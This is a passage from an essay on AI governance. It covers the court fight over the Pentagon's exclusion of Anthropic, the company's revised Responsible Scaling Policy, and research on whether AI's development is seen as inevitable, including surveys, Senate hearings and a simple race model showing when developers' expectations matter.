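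The appeal court in Washington considered a broader procurement law from 2018. It held, by two votes to one, that a supplier can create a supply chain risk without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought that Anthropic shaped Claude's behaviour every time it trained a new version, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using an old one. They also rejected Anthropic's claim that the government had punished it for its opinions about AI safety, because they thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

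Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deception and sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment. If she is right, later contracts will be poor evidence of what suppliers would freely agree to. OpenAI's deal may already reflect that threat. OpenAI announced it hours after the government punished Anthropic, although it had been negotiating with the Pentagon before then.

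Anthropic argued in its petition of 13 October that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had apparently not yet decided, and the exclusion remained in force.

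Anthropic has survived the sanctions, and it sold shares to the public in November. It could refuse partly because most of its customers were outside the military. A smaller company that depended on military contracts would have found it much harder to refuse, even with an identical model.

### Promises that a developer can rewrite

On 24 February, the day Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic loosened a different set of limits that it had imposed on itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had required it to have stricter protections in place or pause development and deployment if a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause.

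Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the policy had done less to persuade others of the danger than the company had hoped. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the future safeguards were beyond what any single company could achieve. For example, researchers at the think tank RAND had concluded that protecting weights against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive put the competitive argument more bluntly, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

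Anthropic committed to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do, but moved stronger measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish non-binding safety goals, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, recounts that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were at first worried that the new policy made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that the 11 companies with similar policies might weaken theirs. They became more favourable after studying the details, because they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. But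 they noted that Anthropic would still largely be judging its own progress, and that the company's argument implied that it should press harder for regulation.

The old promise was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the October 2024 version let it loosen them if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar provision to its framework in April 2025. Williams and Freund also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. OpenAI had the opposite incentive under its old contract with Microsoft, because declaring AGI would have freed it from obligations.

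No other party can demand payment or sue if a developer changes a policy of this kind. Anthropic revised its policy three more times by the end of May 2026, according to its list of versions. Unlike the teams in the model by Han and colleagues, Anthropic faced no set penalty and risked mainly its reputation. Some parts of these policies have since become legal duties, which a company cannot drop so easily.

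OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policies in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. Both companies later won Pentagon contracts, so the prospect of a large customer may have influenced these changes as much as competition from more capable rivals did.

Competition has also strengthened some commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms won it users, and its Claude app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store. Two days after dropping the commitment to pause, Anthropic gave up a government contract to keep its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Keeping those limits lost it one customer and, as it turned out, brought sanctions, but it could go on improving its models.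 A pause would have been a much greater sacrifice, because it would have stopped that work while rivals were free to continue. Anthropic never paused under the old policy, so nobody knows whether its rivals would have overtaken it or slowed down too.

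## Studies of the belief that AI's course is inevitable

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, one of its executives said that a unilateral promise made no sense while competitors were racing ahead. A developer that reasons this way also gives its competitors a reason to keep going. The belief that nobody can steer AI could then be partly self-fulfilling, because developers who expect one another to continue may all do so, even if most would have accepted a joint slowdown.

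### Disagreements about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that experts' disagreements about AI's future are mainly about how technology changes over time, and much less about the technology itself. Those they call transformationalists expect AGI to change society profoundly, while sceptics doubt that AI can or will. Strong transformationalists consider the change certain, and weak ones consider it likely. Weak sceptics make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth, while strong sceptics think such forecasts have little value.

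Everyone in this dispute has to take a position on whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether innovation will keep accelerating. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis disagree about acceleration. Both accept that a single technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off. Kurzweil thinks that each technology is replaced by a faster one, so overall progress stays exponential, while Modis thinks that overall progress will level off too.

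Past data can hardly settle whether growth is exponential or follows an S-curve, because the two curves start out almost the same. When a standard S-curve has reached 5% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only about 5% higher. At half the ceiling the exponential is twice as high, and at 90% it is ten times as high. Sceptics can also trust their S-curves too much. In 2005 Modis fitted one to American internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but Fisher and Severini put it at around 92%.

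Fisher and Severini conclude that these questions have no scientific answers. That seems too strong for the question about acceleration, since some of the sceptical arguments they report concern the limits of AI systems in 2024, and researchers can check those arguments against later systems. Their paper is also about whether AGI will transform society, and someone who is certain that it will can still think a treaty could settle who owns AGI.

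Fisher and Severini end with the argument that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. They find this self-fulfilling effect plausible but do not test it. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made a similar point in 1993, when he argued that people would stop at nothing to be first.

### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, looked for determinism in one text from each of three camps. They asked how each text describes the future, the social order and the role of science, and whether it presents AI's development as inevitable or as something people can shape. They interpreted passages rather than scoring the texts.

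| Camp | Text | What they found it treats as inevitable | What could change the outcome, according to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who fear extinction | MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Loss of human control | An international "off switch" for AI development |
| Accelerationists | Marc Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Prosperity through technology and free markets | Regulation, for the worse |
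| Critics of present harms | Distributed AI Research Institute, *Research Philosophy* (2022) | Technology that deepens inequality | Community control of research, and refusing to build some systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in all three texts, but the last column casts doubt on this. A claim that something will happen unless people act is a conditional forecast, and MIRI would have no reason to campaign for a halt if it thought a halt was impossible. Even Andreessen, an investor, attacks regulation because he thinks it would be effective and harmful. None of the texts claims that only one form of governance could last.

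Three texts also cannot show how common a belief is, even within the camps that produced them. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose well-known organisations and authors, and set out to study how the camps present AI's future as inevitable, which assumes that the camps do so. The researchers describe their results as a snapshot.

In 2022, Bareis and Katzenbach compared policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, but their plans for it differed.

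### Executives and senators

Other researchers have studied what powerful people say about AI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei and argues that both make AGI look like the natural next step in human progress. Part of its evidence is that Altman wrote that the technology "worked", not that people made it work. This is weak evidence, because scientists also say that a successful experiment "worked". *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds that AI executives often describe technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. Because one category covers both "main" and "inevitable", its frequency does not show how often executives claim inevitability.

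*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) looks for common themes in six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach argues that industry witnesses presented AI as unstoppable and that senators took up the idea. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said at the third hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first, so in this case the senator was not copying the witness.

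Leach's best example is Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, who said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach takes this as a sign that Blumenthal would not consider slowing AI down. Yet less than two months later, in September 2023, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced models to get a licence from an independent regulator. Congress did not pass the proposal, but Blumenthal had still sought to set conditions on AI development despite doubting that a pause would happen.

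Leach also notes that the industry called AI inevitable while warning that strict rules would make it stagnate. The two claims are compatible if development will continue somewhere in the world but could leave the United States. In that case, the industry's argument is about which country leads, and it leaves open whether several countries could agree on a rule.

### What surveys have asked

Hearings show what a few officials say in public. Surveys cover many more people, but most of their questions are about whether AI *should* slow down, and far fewer are about whether it *can*.

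Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report a poll of US adults, published on 8 October 2026, in which 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% thought the pace "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar result for 17–23 February 2026, with 63% saying "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% unsure. These answers don't show whether respondents think AI's course is inevitable, because a person who answers "too fast" may believe either that Congress could slow AI down next year or that nobody ever could.

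In the October poll, about eight in ten respondents also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This suggests many people think the government could make a difference, but people can call a goal important without expecting anyone to achieve it.

An earlier Pew survey, published in April 2025, came closer to measuring what people think is possible. It found that 62% of US adults and 53% of AI experts had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. But people may doubt a government because they think it is incompetent or too close to the industry, rather than because they think the technology can't be regulated.

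The largest survey of researchers on this belief is by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, they asked people who had published AI papers whether they agreed with a set of statements. Of the 4,260 people whose answers they used, 51% agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. An earlier report on the same data, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), summed this up as "a sense of technological inevitability in AI research".

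That summary goes a little beyond the question. The statement gave no definition of AGI and no date, so a researcher could agree with it and still think laws might delay AGI for decades. The sample may also be unusual. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which includes people who started the survey but did not finish it. They used answers from about 4% of the 99,516 people they invited.

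Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 29% of the researchers surveyed were in favour of developing AI as quickly as possible and about 40% were against. Those who thought AGI inevitable were significantly more likely to be in favour. Their belief may have made restraint look pointless, but enthusiasm for AI could also lead people to both opinions. About 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main concern, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable.

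Two thirds of all respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. Even with the smallest possible overlap, about a third of those who thought AGI inevitable must have been among them. They evidently thought that people could still be held responsible for an inevitable technology.

### When expectations matter

The self-fulfilling argument sounds general, but it works only in some situations. In the race modelled by Han and colleagues, each team did better by cutting corners, whatever its rival did. With the payoffs from that race, a team that thinks its rival will be safe with probability q can expect

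- 0.5q from being safe, and
- 0.75q + 0.375(1 − q) from cutting corners.

A team in this race will cut corners even if it is certain that its rival won't, so pessimism or optimism about the rival makes no difference.

This changes if a team that cuts corners against a safe rival has to pay a penalty:

| Penalty | Payoff from cutting corners against a safe rival | Being safe pays if the chance that the rival is safe exceeds |
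|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | Never |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | 79% |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 56% |

With the larger penalty, two teams will both be safe if each puts the other's chance of being safe at 60%, but both will cut corners if each puts it at 50%, even though their technology, prize and penalty are the same. Either way, the rival's behaviour will seem to confirm what each team expected. Expectations therefore matter most once some safeguard makes breaking an agreement unattractive, and without one, persuading developers to be hopeful would change nothing.

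Pessimism can also prevent anyone from creating the safeguard. A government that expects its rival to refuse a treaty has little reason to draft one or to develop inspection methods. Officials can then take the lack of an agreement as evidence that the rival would have refused, even though nobody proposed one.

American policy towards China shows some signs of this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a news report that every private conversation with Biden's senior officials about AI came back to China. It also quotes the argument that the race between the two countries began as a fiction, spread largely by people who benefit from it. According to Ortutay and Sanders, President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Despite this fear of China, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control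 the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### What would count as proof

The best evidence would be a case in which a negotiator changed position after learning something new about the other side's intentions, while the technology and the stakes stayed the same. Private records would be more convincing than speeches, because governments often state their expectations in public to influence one another. Researchers could also give players in an experiment different but truthful information about how earlier players had behaved, then compare how safely each group played.

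None of these studies has produced such evidence. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how deterministic ideas reach policymakers and suggest that later researchers interview the people involved. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, people were more likely to take risks after an opponent had done so, but they were reacting to what the opponent did, not to a prediction. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its commitment has the same weakness as evidence, because its rivals were in fact releasing stronger models. When OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on AI in November 2026, Anthropic answered within days and offered to collaborate, but the companies have not agreed on anything.

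The atomic bomb is a partial precedent, because work on it continued after an expectation that had helped to start it proved mistaken. Fear that Germany would build a bomb first helped to persuade the American government to start its own project. In November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the United States had built most of the factories, was still at war with Japan and had begun to think about the Soviet Union.

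### Who gains from each belief

Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling, who study technology policy, argue that power over technology is concentrated among groups that find determinism convenient (University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026)). A company that calls its product inevitable does not have to justify building it. Mechanize was recruiting people to bring about the automation it called inevitable.

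As determinists can point out, a belief may be convenient and still be true, so critics have to examine the claim as well as the motive. Dally told the senators that AI software could travel anywhere in the world "at the press of a button". He was right about software, but his company sells chips, which cannot travel that way and which the government was already controlling. His commercial interest may explain why he chose software as his example.

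The motives behind a claim matter more when outsiders cannot check it. A developer that says it will continue regardless of what its rivals do knows its own plans better than anyone. But it also gains if others believe it, because they may stop trying to restrain it.

People who stress choice have interests too. Smith and Stirling recommend wider public participation in decisions about technology and promote methods for organising it. Fisher and Severini want more philosophers, historians and political theorists in debates about AI, which would increase demand for scholars like themselves. Executives can also benefit from saying that governments are able to control AI. Andreessen has accused some of them of wanting rules that would protect their companies from start-ups.

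Campaigners have a reason to make public support for restraint look strong. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three quarters of 2,000 US adults wanted strong regulation. The institute had organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) goes further and says that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". The concern is real, since Pew and AP-NORC also found that most people thought AI was moving too fast. But people can think this without opposing AI, and about half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to give high priority to promoting innovation.

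Someone who claims that society could organise AI differently should be able to describe a workable alternative, including who would pay for it, who would enforce it and why competitors would not displace it.
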